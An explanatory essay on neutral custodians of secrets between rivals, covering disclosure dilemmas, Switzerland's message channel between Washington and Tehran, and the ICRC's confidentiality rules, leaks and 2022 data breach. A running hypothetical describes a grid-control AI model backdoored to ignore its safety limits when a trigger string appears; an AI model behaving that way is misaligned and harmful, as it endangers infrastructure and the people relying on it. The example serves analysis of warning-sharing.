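# Neutral intermediaries as confidential custodians of sensitive information between rivals

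## What is a confidential custodian, and why would rivals use one?

A confidential custodian is a neutral body that holds sensitive information from one party and decides, under agreed rules, what others may learn. The party that hands over the information is the depositor, which can be a state, a firm or sometimes a single person. A recipient is any party to whom the custodian passes some or all of the information. Rivals use a custodian when they distrust each other but would both gain from sharing certain facts, such as that a captured pilot is alive or that software they both use has a security flaw.

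A useful warning to a rival tends to reveal sensitive information about the sender. A government that tells a rival how attackers could shut down the rival's power stations helps the rival protect them, but it may also disclose a weakness (its own stations had the same fault), a capability (its engineers can find such faults) or a source (someone among the attackers is passing it information).

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two competing AI companies, published a warning of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The warning still revealed that such flaws exist and that work with AI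 models can find them. It could do some good without the details because an organisation can switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. It would have been much less useful if no replacement had been ready. Even so, it came at the end of a week in which conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

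### Silence, the rival or a custodian

Whoever holds such information can stay silent, tell the rival directly, or tell a custodian.

Silence fully protects a secret, and states and firms usually choose it. The holder of a secret may gain if others learn it, but they can then adapt in ways that hurt the holder. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to Carnegie and Carson, American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but kept the evidence to themselves.

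If a state stays silent, its rival stays exposed, and the damage may spread beyond the rival's border. The rival may also misread an incident. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that, where major powers already mistrust each other, one side could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If a state knows the incident was an accident but keeps quiet, its rival has to guess whether it was deliberate.

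Telling the rival directly is quicker than using a custodian, and no third party has to learn anything. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), argue for a direct line between the two governments, partly because fewer participants means fewer competing agendas. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). (An AI incident is an event in which the failure, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm.) One drawback of telling the rival directly is that it gets everything in the message. Another is that it may not answer. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according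 to Karson and Koh. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice.

A party can tell its rival only the conclusion and leave out the sensitive details, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing". Carnegie and Carson find two faults in this. The recipient often needs the details in order to act. The details would also make the claim believable, which matters because the party making it nearly always has a stake in the outcome. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to supply its firms' input costs, saying that the figures would help their competitors. Outsiders could not tell whether that was true or whether South Korea was hiding evidence against itself.

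A custodian sees the details so that the recipient does not have to. Carnegie and Carson's best example is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Governments had photographs and intercepted messages that could convict people, but using them was risky. After Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders went back and destroyed the mass graves. The tribunal then wrote procedures for protecting confidential material, and the United States began to supply evidence it had been holding back. This helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and others. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential.

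In exchange, the depositor depends on a staff, a building and a legal status that it does not control, and on someone else's judgement about what to pass on. The most obvious danger is a leak. Practitioners told Carnegie and Carson that leaks were rare at the organisations they studied, though one official admitted that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of the systems there. Carnegie and Carson reply that imperfect security is still useful because it keeps out nearly everybody else. That seems right for a firm's price list, where the harm comes from many competitors seeing it. It is much less reassuring when the depositor fears one particular reader and that reader has the best hackers.

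A bigger limit is that the theory in *Secrets in Global Governance* concerns evidence that a state would like others to have, because it incriminates a rival or clears the state's own name. Carnegie and Carson see no dilemma when evidence incriminates its holder, because the holder simply keeps it. Yet many of the most important warnings incriminate the depositor, because its own system failed. A custodian can make disclosure less damaging, but the depositor still needs a reason to disclose, such as the fear that a rival will mistake an accident for an attack, or the hope that the rival will share its own warnings in return.

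### Three existing custodians

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is an independent humanitarian organisation whose tasks under the Geneva Conventions include visiting prisoners in wartime. It depends on the trust of the authorities who run the prisons, and every ICRC employment contract contains a pledge of discretion, as the judges noted in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999).

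The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, uses declarations and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also runs a database of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material. According to the IAEA (2025), the database depends on voluntary reports and is open only to participating states and a few bodies such as Interpol.

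The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, receives reports of security flaws in software. It passes them privately to the firms that make the software, many of them competitors, so the firms can prepare fixes before the flaws become public.

### Who decides, and who gets to see

Two rules govern most of what a custodian does with a deposit, and intelligence services routinely use both. Originator control means that information may be passed on only with the supplier's consent; American intelligence documents under this rule are marked ORCON. Need-to-know means that people receive only the information their task requires. In practice, this involves rules on how sensitive each document is, a list of the staff who may open it, and penalties for staff who disclose its contents. Carnegie and Carson found that states briefing an international organisation often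 go further and speak only to a few named people they have vetted.

The need-to-know and originator control rules can conflict. Suppose an engineer in one country urgently needs a technical detail supplied by a depositor in another, and the depositor refuses consent or can't be reached. The engineer would qualify for the detail under need-to-know, but originator control forbids the custodian from sharing it. Depositors will want originator control to prevail every time, and a custodian that agrees will probably receive more secrets but deliver fewer warnings. The parties have to decide which rule prevails before an emergency happens.

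### Neutral, impartial, independent

People often use "neutrality", "impartiality" and "independence" interchangeably. Neutrality means taking no side in a dispute, impartiality means treating like cases alike, and independence means taking no orders. Even the judges in the ICTY case described impartiality as working "without taking sides" and neutrality in almost the same terms.

A national Red Cross society in a country at war can be impartial without being fully independent. Its nurses may treat wounded enemies exactly as they treat their own soldiers, but the society must obey its country's laws and assist its government's humanitarian services, even though the movement's principles also require it to keep its autonomy. In a commentary on those principles, Pictet conceded that a substantial number of societies fall far short of them, and he attributed long-lasting breaches to the law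 or the power of the state. An enemy commander could sensibly trust such a society with wounded men but not with a secret, because its government might demand the information.

The ICRC's *Back to basics* (2022) treats neutrality and independence as practical ways to win the trust, or at least the acceptance, of everyone involved, and gives them no moral value of their own. Nils Melzer, the ICRC's director of law and policy, similarly said in *Interview with Nils Melzer* that neutrality is not indifference to the cause of a conflict, but that the organisation could not act as an intermediary without it. If that is right, a custodian's good intentions matter little unless the rivals believe it is neutral, and either of them can stop believing that.

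### Five tasks

A custodian may carry a message without reading it, hold a secret, filter it for each recipient, check whether it is true, or publish totals. Broadly, each task requires the custodian to understand more than the one before, so the parties must trust it more.

Two rival states, A and B, use the same freely available AI model to balance the load on their electricity grids. Someone has tampered with the model so that it ignores its safety limits whenever its input contains a certain string of characters. A discovered this after the model caused a blackout in one of its ports. A's engineers traced the fault with a testing tool that nobody else has, and an informant named the criminal group responsible. B has had no blackout yet. The two grids are connected, so A would like B to fix the model, but A would rather not tell B about the port, the tool or the informant.

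A custodian can carry information between rivals. For example, A could give it a sealed file addressed to B's grid regulator. The custodian needs a working address and a reputation for reliability, but no engineers. B might accept an envelope from a neutral body even if it would refuse a call from A. The custodian doesn't filter the contents, though, so B will read whatever A wrote.

**Holding.** A might instead deposit the whole file on the condition that it stays shut unless B suffers a similar blackout. If that happens and B blames A, the file will show that A already knew of the tampering and had traced it to someone else. Now the custodian needs a safe, vetted staff and some protection against courts, perhaps for years. It also has to know enough about the contents to recognise a similar blackout when one occurs. (Cryptography can do some of this work without a human custodian.)

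**Filtering** requires someone to read the file. B's grid operators should get the name and version of the model and an instruction to block the string. The programmers who maintain the model also need the technical traces. A third state that uses different software needs nothing. Crossing out the word "port" will not be enough, because if the note to B gives the date of the failure, B can look up which of A's cities lost power that evening. The string itself might be a clue if only a tool like A's could have found it. So the staff must understand the engineering and have a fair idea of what B already knows. A has to trust them not to reveal too much, while B has to trust, with no way to check, that they have left out nothing it needs.

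**Checking.** B has reason to be suspicious, since A may want it to switch off a working model or may want to see which operators react. The custodian can run the model on its own computers, enter the string and watch what happens. If the model fails as A described, the custodian can tell B that the custodian's staff reproduced the fault, so B no longer has to rely on A's word. The test can't show who tampered with the model. That claim rests on an informant whom the custodian will never meet, so a careful custodian would confirm the fault but decline to name a culprit. Even this limited check requires engineers, equipment and the right to ask A for more records, so A must show the custodian things that it shows nobody else. Carnegie and Carson put checking before any sharing of findings, but with a blackout possibly hours away, the custodian may have to send the warning first and mark it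 as unchecked.

A custodian can publish totals from the reports it receives. At the end of the year, it might announce that it received eleven reports of AI incidents in energy systems, four of them involving tampering. The IAEA does something similar with its trafficking database, which recorded 147 incidents in 2024. Three probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and for another 21 there was too little information to judge the intent. If a custodian counts reports without checking them, its totals measure only what depositors claim. To produce meaningful figures, its staff must compare every depositor's file with all the others and sort them by the same standard. They must also consider what readers could infer, because a table showing a single blackout at a port could reveal the secret of the depositor that reported it. Totals can also make states that report faithfully look more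 careless than those that report nothing. Only 32 of the 145 states in the IAEA's database reported any of the 2024 incidents, so a table by country could have this effect even if the custodian treated every state alike.

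## How do neutral states carry messages between enemies?

When two states break off diplomatic relations, they close their embassies in each other's capitals and lose the usual way to send a message or help a citizen in trouble. A third state, called a protecting power, can then look after one state's interests in the other. Switzerland first did this work in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, and it has represented the United States in Iran since 1980.

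Much of the work is routine consular business, such as the passport applications that Swiss staff in Tehran handle for Americans. Switzerland bills Washington about two million francs a year for this, according to a 2012 figure in Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions*. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) also offers the American and Iranian governments a confidential channel for messages, which it describes in *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran*.

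### Who has to agree

When states break off relations or withdraw their diplomats, Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) lets a state ask another government to look after its affairs and citizens in the host country, provided that the host country accepts the choice. Article 46 allows a state with a mission in a country to temporarily look after the interests of a state without one, if the host country agrees beforehand.

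Three governments must consent to the arrangement. In April 2019 the United States asked Switzerland to represent it in Venezuela, but nine months later Nicolás Maduro's government had still not approved, according to *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report by Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give protecting powers further duties in wartime. Under Article 8 of the first three Conventions and Article 9 of the fourth, they help apply the rules and monitor whether the warring parties follow them, which includes visiting prisoners. Article 5 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires the parties to appoint protecting powers as soon as a conflict begins, but each appointment still needs the enemy's acceptance. If the parties can't agree on a state, the ICRC may offer to stand in, but it also needs their consent. States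 have rarely appointed protecting powers under these articles since 1949.

Articles 45 and 46 of the Vienna Convention do not mention secret messages or specify whether the carrier may read them. Article 27 protects an embassy's official correspondence and allows it to use codes, so Iran may not lawfully open Swiss diplomatic mail. The remaining rules come from habit and agreements between the governments, which may be secret.

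A protecting power differs from a host, which provides a building, guards and privacy for talks, and from a mediator, which discusses the substance with both sides, suggests terms and presses them to accept. One state can combine these roles. In December 2019, for example, Swiss officials directed a prisoner exchange in a hangar at Zurich airport while the American envoy and the Iranian foreign minister sat in separate rooms.

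### From Washington to Tehran in January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, the most important figure in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. As soon as the US government confirmed the death, it sent Iran a message urging it not to escalate. Hinshaw and colleagues reconstructed the message's route from interviews with American and Swiss officials.

The message travelled over a secure Swiss network that links the Swiss embassy in Washington, the foreign ministry in Bern and the embassy in Tehran. It came out of an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room in Tehran. Only the most senior officials have the key cards for the equipment. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, hand-delivered the message to the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, early that Friday morning.

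Zarif reacted angrily and called the US secretary of state a bully. On 4 January President Trump announced on Twitter that he had picked 52 targets in Iran, and Zarif answered there in similar style the next day. That same day, Zarif also called Leitner with a reply for Washington that American officials described as more restrained. Iran later fired missiles at two bases housing American troops. It then told the Americans in another fax that this was its retaliation and that it would stop there, according to Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which summarised a *New York Times* report.

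Enemies have a practical reason to use a neutral state's network. A direct encrypted line requires both ends to use the same cipher, and governments dislike sharing theirs, as *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) points out.

American officials said the exchange helped to prevent miscalculation, though they had used the channel themselves, so their praise is not independent evidence. Iran may have meant to stop after one attack anyway, but the last fax was still useful because Washington could not tell from the missiles alone whether more were coming.

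### What the carrier reads, adds and leaves out

Swiss diplomats, who carry messages between Washington and Tehran, call the role "Briefträger", or postman. They can probably read the messages, because the encryption keeps out outsiders but the Swiss own the machines and the keys. Washington and Tehran could hide a text from them only by agreeing on a private code.

Whether the Swiss change the messages is harder to establish. Former Swiss ambassadors told the *Journal* that messages on the channel are always precise, diplomatic and unemotional. The two governments may write carefully, or an intermediary may edit what they write. The foreign ministry confirmed that messages had passed but declined to say more. Knowledge of the messages seems limited even within the Swiss service. Philippe Welti, a former ambassador to Tehran who once handled such messages, wrote in *Switzerland's former ambassador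 to Iran* (2026) that he could "only assume" what had passed in 2020.

The carrier seems to pass on more than the written messages. Zarif's outburst was not part of Iran's written reply, yet American officials knew about it, probably from Leitner, who had handed him the note. The Swiss ambassador also regularly visits Washington for closed meetings with defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials who want to understand Iranian politics. This is consistent with the role of a protecting power, a neutral state that represents one side. Iranian officials therefore have reason to assume that their remarks to the ambassador may reach the Americans.

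Swiss discretion can also leave a dispute unresolved. Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024 and said it had given several countries, including the United States, 72 hours' notice. Washington said it heard through Switzerland only once the attack was under way. The Swiss foreign ministry presumably knew when it had passed on the warning, but Swissinfo reported that the ministry refused to comment. Answering would have settled the dispute, but it would also have shown both governments that the ministry might disclose their messages.

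Switzerland also benefits from carrying messages. In January 2020 its diplomats were seeking US permission for Swiss banks to finance exports of food and medicine to Iran. A former ambassador said openly that the role was good for Swiss interests. This self-interest does not necessarily make the Swiss partial, and it gives them a reason to protect their reputation for discretion.

### A smaller business, and a refusal

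During the Second World War, Switzerland held 219 mandates for 35 governments, including major powers on both sides, according to Swissinfo. It held 24 in 1973 and, by Swissinfo's count, six in April 2024. That last count includes the mandate for Saudi Arabia in Iran, although the Swiss foreign ministry says it ended in 2023. Part of this decline is good news, because Iran and Saudi Arabia restored relations and no longer needed a go-between.

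In 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine in Russia. Switzerland and Ukraine had finished negotiating the mandate on 10 August. Its main purpose was consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*. On 11 August Russia's foreign ministry said that Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state", as DW's *Moscow* (2022) reported. The ministry objected that Switzerland had joined Western sanctions.

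The Swiss government had answered that charge in February, when it adopted the European Union's sanctions, by arguing that neutrality forbids military help to either side but permits economic sanctions. This is a respectable reading of the law, but it could not save the mandate. Switzerland acts only if all those involved agree, as the foreign ministry states in *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*, so Russia could refuse without proving its charge.

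Iran has been more tolerant. It kept the Swiss channel even after the Swiss foreign ministry publicly condemned its April 2024 attack on Israel. Cyrus Schayegh, a historian at the Geneva Graduate Institute, predicted at the time that Iran would keep the channel because the Americans trust the Swiss. How willing a state is to accept a neutral intermediary seems to depend heavily on whether it wants the channel.

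### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry said the channel between the United States and Iran was still active in both directions, according to Reuters' *US Iran diplomatic channel remains open Switzerland says* (2026). On 11 March the ministry closed the Swiss embassy in Tehran because it could no longer guarantee its staff's safety, and the ambassador and five colleagues left by land. The FDFA (2026) announced that it would keep the channel open and could exercise the American mandate from anywhere. Four staff members returned in April, and the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026) confirmed that the channel had stayed open in the meantime. The sealed room and the ambassador's trip to the minister were evidently useful but not essential.

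Other countries did the mediating. Pakistan, which represents Iran's interests in Washington, hosted talks in April that failed. Welti, a former Swiss ambassador, argued that Switzerland would do better because Pakistan had bombed Iranian territory in January 2024 and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. His background makes him hardly impartial on this question. Pakistan continued to mediate, together with Qatar.

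Qatar and Pakistan had advantages that Switzerland lacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* pointed to Qatar's experience as a broker and to Pakistan's location, military weight and renewed relevance in Washington. Schayegh had argued in 2024 that Gulf states may have contacts in Iran that the Swiss do not, and that they would be caught in the crossfire of a war. A mediator has to push both sides, so it helps to have influence over them and something to lose. But having a lot at stake is a drawback for a custodian of secrets, because it gives the custodian a motive to use what it reads.

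In June the United States and Iran reached a 14-point memorandum of understanding, and Switzerland hosted the talks on carrying it out at Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne. Iran Herald's *Switzerland welcomes constructive progress made in US-Iran talks* quotes a Swiss foreign ministry statement that called Switzerland the "facilitator" and Qatar and Pakistan the mediators. A host can keep its own officials quiet but has little control over what its guests disclose. On 20 June the ministry refused to say who was there, citing confidentiality, but the news site Axios had already reported the travel plans of senior figures on both sides, according to Xinhua's *Switzerland says continues to provide discreet, reliable setting for U.S.-Iran talks* (2026).

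The talks ran through the night of 21–22 June. The parties agreed on a committee, a 60-day timetable for a final deal and a direct communication line meant to "avoid incidents and miscommunication" in the Strait of Hormuz. A direct line makes sense there because a naval officer watching an unidentified boat approach cannot wait for a message to go through Bern.

However, the line was to last only for the 60 days in which Iran had promised merchant ships free passage, according to Iran Herald's *Iran, US establish communication line to safeguard shipping through Hormuz, say mediators*. A few days later, an Iranian security source described it as political, not military, in Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged* (2026). If that is right, the officers on the ships would still have had to go through politicians.

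*Pakistan renews mediation offer, invites US and Iran to talks* (Benari, 2026) reports that the memorandum collapsed within weeks and hostilities resumed. The 60 days would have run out by late August. In August, Switzerland told Russian reporters that it was in contact with both governments about possible talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Швейцария поддерживает контакты с США и Ираном, сообщил МИД страны* (2026).

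Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) reported that at the start of December Qatar was still trying to revive negotiations after an impasse of several months. Trump said he was no longer pursuing an agreement. On 4 December Pakistan's prime minister again invited the United States and Iran to Islamabad. Two days later Germany's foreign minister said the two sides were moving towards agreement on the main points but did not trust each other over who should act first, according to Al Bayan's *باكستان وقطر تنقّبان عن اتفاق سريع بين أمريكا وإيران* (2026). By then the two governments had several ways to exchange messages but no reason to believe the messages they received.

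### Carrying a message without understanding it

The messages of January 2020 suited a carrier with no technical training because they were short and concerned what each government intended to do, which a foreign minister can judge well. The Swiss delivered them quickly and privately, and made certain who had sent them, so Zarif did not have to wonder whether the note from Leitner was a forgery.

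A technical warning is harder to carry. In the earlier example, state A wants to warn state B about the tampered AI model that both use on their electricity grids. An ambassador could give B's foreign minister the name of the model and the string of characters that triggers the fault, perhaps within hours. B would know that the warning came from A's government, but the ambassador could not say whether it was true. If someone miscopied one character of the string, nobody along the route would notice. Questions from B's engineers and the answers to them would also have to go through the diplomats.

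A might attach the tampered files as proof. B would then have to consider whether the files were themselves an attack, and the ambassador could not reassure it. The ambassador also could not safely remove anything, because a diplomat can recognise an insult and leave it out but would not know which line of a computer log reveals how A found the fault.

At Bürgenstock the parties set up separate working groups for nuclear issues, sanctions and monitoring. Diplomats can keep two governments talking about Iran's uranium, but they cannot measure it. Questions about such measurements underlie Iran's dispute with the IAEA.

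An intermediary that does not understand the messages it carries is less able to exploit their secrets, but it may also fail to notice that its own equipment is unsafe. In February 2020 journalists revealed that American and German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. This gave them easier access to the messages of more than 100 countries. The Swiss government received secure versions, but a Swiss broadcaster later reported that a competitor, Omnisec, had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, according to *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran*. Nothing shows that the Tehran line used such a device. If it had, even a discreet ambassador could have been unaware that someone else was reading the faxes.

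## How does the Red Cross keep confidences, and when does it speak out?

The ICRC's field representatives, called delegates, inspect prisons in person, whereas a Swiss ambassador carrying a note between Washington and Tehran needs to see only the note. Delegates often learn things that could disgrace or convict the officials who let them in, and those officials decide whether they can come back.

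In a war between states, the Geneva Conventions entitle ICRC delegates to interview prisoners of war and interned civilians without witnesses. In civil wars and unrest, the ICRC usually has to negotiate an agreement first with the state or authority that holds the prisoners.

### Inside a prison visit

A detaining power must accept five conditions before the ICRC begins visits. Delegates must have access to every prisoner covered by the Conventions or the agreement, wherever they are held. Delegates must also be able to enter every room that prisoners use. They must be free to speak in private with any prisoner they choose, and to return as often as necessary. The authorities must give delegates a complete list of prisoners or let them compile one.

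These conditions make it harder to stage a visit. A governor who chose the interviewees could present only healthy prisoners, and one who expected a single visit could clean the cells for a day. The list also makes it harder for guards to make a prisoner disappear, because someone outside knows they are holding that person.

At the start of a visit, the governor meets the delegates and explains how the prison works and what has changed since the last visit. Staff then show them around, including the kitchens, the clinic, the punishment cells and any interrogation rooms. A doctor or an engineer may accompany them. The delegates then interview prisoners in private for as long as necessary. They also register prisoners who seem vulnerable, to ask for them by name on the next visit. At a final meeting, the delegates tell the governor what they found, recommend changes and note the governor's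 answers.

The ICRC then sends the authorities a confidential report. It includes what a prisoner said in private only if the prisoner expressly agrees, according to the ICRC's *Respect for the life and dignity of the detainees*. This is originator control, with the prisoner as the depositor. Consent doesn't fully protect the prisoner, because a guard who reads about beatings in a small wing may be able to guess who complained. Delegates also check what a prisoner says against other accounts and what they saw themselves.

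Much of the follow-up is practical. The ICRC may supply medicine, help repair the water system, train staff or carry messages between prisoners and their families. On later visits, delegates can check whether the governor kept any promises.

### Silence with conditions

The ICRC offers to keep its criticism of a detaining power private in return for access and a serious response. It set out these terms in *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), a policy that replaced guidelines from 1981. The argument is that officials can discuss a problem more frankly if they don't expect it to appear in the press. For similar reasons the ICRC refuses to testify in court, and in 1993 it warned that it might lose access to victims if it testified, according to *Recognition of the ICRC's long-standing rule of confidentiality* (2000).

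Confidentiality also binds the authorities, who may not publish any part of a report or pass it to anyone else. Otherwise a government could quote a favorable paragraph about the kitchens and leave out the findings about beatings. The ICRC has traditionally reserved the right to publish the whole report if a government releases a misleading version.

The ICRC owes this silence only while the authorities take its recommendations seriously. If they don't, it may quietly ask another party with influence over them, usually a government, for help. It can share confidential findings for this purpose, but only as far as strictly necessary and with people it trusts to keep them private. So a detaining power doesn't have full originator control over what delegates learn in its prisons.

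The ICRC may also announce that its private dialogue with the authorities is going badly, without describing the abuses or its recommendations. This puts some pressure on the authorities and keeps outsiders from mistaking its silence for approval.

The last resort is to state publicly that a party has violated humanitarian law. Under the 2005 policy, four conditions must all hold:

1. The violations are major, and they are repeated or likely to be.
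2. Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and on what scale.
3. Private approaches to the party, and any attempt to enlist others, have failed to end the violations.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people whom the violations harm or threaten.

The ICRC published its guidelines partly so that governments could predict what it would do, but they can't predict it very precisely because the fourth condition requires a difficult judgement. Publicity might provoke guards to punish current prisoners but protect people the same army arrests later. Under the policy, the ICRC must consider both groups, and it has a greater responsibility when its delegates witness grave events unknown to the public. Even when all four conditions hold, the ICRC may speak out but isn't obliged to.

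It rarely uses that right, but on 29 June 2007 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, condemned the military government of Myanmar. The army had forced thousands of prisoners to carry supplies for its troops, and soldiers had abused villagers near the Thai border and destroyed their food. Delegates had gathered most of the evidence between 2000 and 2005 and repeatedly raised it with the government, with little result.

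By then the ICRC had little access left to lose in Myanmar. It had stopped visiting prisons because the government insisted that members of a pro-government organisation accompany its delegates, which would have ruined the private interviews. The visits resumed in 2013, after a change of government. Speaking out evidently didn't exclude the ICRC for good, but the case is weak evidence of what would happen if an organisation condemned a government while still visiting its prisons. The procedure can also be slow, and in this case the public heard about some of the abuses years after the delegates did.

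### Two leaked reports

In February 2004 the ICRC gave the American-led coalition in Iraq a report on its prison visits the previous year. At Abu Ghraib, delegates had found guards keeping prisoners naked in dark, empty cells. The *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the report on 7 May, little more than a week after American television broadcast photographs of abuse at the prison. The ICRC confirmed that the report was genuine and objected to its publication.

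Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. American and British officials had copies, so the leak probably came from the recipients' side. The Pentagon then ordered commanders to send ICRC reports promptly to senior officials in Washington and to guard them like secret documents. Sending the reports to Washington addressed a worse problem than the leak, because complaints about abuse could otherwise go no further than officers who did not want to act on them.

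The second report concerned fourteen men whom the CIA had held in secret prisons, some for more than four years. The ICRC had asked for access to such prisoners but had not received it. Delegates first met the fourteen in late 2006, after their transfer to Guantánamo Bay. In February 2007 the ICRC sent the CIA the report, which concluded that the men's treatment amounted to torture. The journalist Mark Danner obtained a copy and published it through the *New York Review of Books* in 2009, without naming a source. The ICRC again said it regretted the publication.

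The second leak did not end the secret prisons, because President Obama had ordered the CIA to close them in January 2009, two months before Danner's first article. The same order required American agencies to notify the ICRC of prisoners taken in armed conflict and to give it timely access. The leak did give the public the prisoners' own detailed accounts. The prisoners had spoken to delegates in private, and consent to share an account with the authorities does not cover making it public.

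The ICRC continued to visit prisoners held by the United States after both leaks, but Washington had little reason to punish it for something an American official had probably done. Washington might have reacted quite differently if the ICRC had published the reports itself, so the continued visits are weak evidence that publicity is less dangerous to access than the ICRC fears.

### The 2022 data breach

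The worst known breach of the ICRC's own systems was a cyber-attack, not a leak by a disloyal official. In January 2022 the organisation found that intruders had accessed records on more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, separated families and prisoners. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

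The intruders had entered on 9 November 2021, The Record reported, and stayed undetected for 70 days. They used a flaw in a password-management program made by Zoho. Zoho had released a fix in September, but the ICRC had failed to install it, according to PortSwigger. The intruders wrote code specifically for the ICRC's servers and disguised themselves as legitimate users. The ICRC's defences blocked some malicious files but missed others, which staff found only after installing new detection tools, Computer Weekly reported.

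The ICRC first said that the attackers had targeted an outside company that stored its data, but later clarified that they had targeted the ICRC's own servers. Its head of data protection, Massimo Marelli, told Devex that the operation was consistent with a state or "state-like" hacker. He did not know who the hackers were, what they wanted or what had happened to the data. A government could use such records to find an opponent's family, and a trafficker could use them to find children who are alone.

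The ICRC shut down the systems behind its family-tracing work, which had been reuniting about twelve people a day with their families. It also changed how it manages software flaws. The wider movement adopted a resolution on protecting humanitarian data in June 2022. By April 2024 a course for data-protection officers, run with Maastricht University, had trained more than 450 humanitarian workers, according to the ICRC and IFRC's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Data* (2024). (The IFRC is the federation of the national societies.)

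The ICRC and IFRC concede that good security will not be enough by itself, so they have also asked states for legal and political protection. In May 2024 the UN Security Council expressed concern about such breaches, though only in the preamble to a resolution. The ICRC is also developing a "digital emblem", an electronic counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof, to mark systems that the law protects. The emblem may stop a soldier from attacking a humanitarian server by mistake, but it would do little against the intruders who broke into the ICRC, because they had tailored their code to its servers and must have known whose they were.

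### Does silence protect prisoners or their jailers?

Critics of the ICRC argue that its silence helps abusers. A government can point to the delegates' visits as a sign of good faith while the public never learns what they found. In October 1942, for example, the ICRC's leaders considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians. They knew that Germany was murdering Jews, but they decided against the appeal, partly for fear of losing access to prisoners of war. The ICRC had almost no access to the people in the extermination camps, so its silence could at best have protected the prisoners of war. It has since called its failure to help the victims of the Holocaust the greatest in its history.

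What happened at Abu Ghraib also supports the critics. Delegates saw abuse there in October 2003 and complained to the American authorities, yet guards took many of the notorious photographs in the following weeks. The army opened its criminal investigation in January 2004, after a soldier handed in the pictures. The ICRC said in May that the Americans had acted on some of its recommendations, so quiet pressure may have improved parts of the prison, but it did not stop the worst abuse in time.

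The ICRC replies that a delegate who is locked out can't help anyone. This is hard to test because the evidence that quiet persuasion works is mostly in reports that the ICRC won't publish. Outsiders hear about failures when somebody leaks a report, but seldom hear about a prison governor who unlocked a punishment cell after a private conversation. The known cases therefore probably make the ICRC look less effective than it is. But the ICRC's belief in its own method is not independent evidence, particularly since it has an institutional interest in keeping its access.

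Discretion doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026 the ICRC confirmed that it had last visited prisoners of war in Russia in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). It had visited more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides since February 2022, mostly in Ukraine. Its spokeswoman said mildly that it "does not have full access to all PoWs".

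Israel had allowed ICRC visits to Palestinian prisoners for decades but stopped them after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The government argued that visits should not resume until Hamas had returned the bodies of all the hostages. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners* reports that security officials also feared terrorist groups could exploit information passed through seemingly innocent channels. A delegate who carries family news might indeed carry a coded message without knowing it, but that risk could more easily justify screening messages or restricting particular prisoners than banning every visit. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously ruled the blanket ban unlawful, finding that the state had offered no coherent legal basis for it.

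The ruling did not restore the ICRC's access to the prisons. Israel National News' *Haaretz against Ben Gvir* (2026) reports that the Prison Service drew up a procedure restricting the visits and that an Israeli civil rights group opposed it. The ICRC (2026) announced that its team toured a military detention facility on 9 September but had no contact with prisoners. The head of its delegation called the meeting "a step in the right direction". The visits had still not resumed in early November, according to Libnanews' *Détenus palestiniens* (2026).

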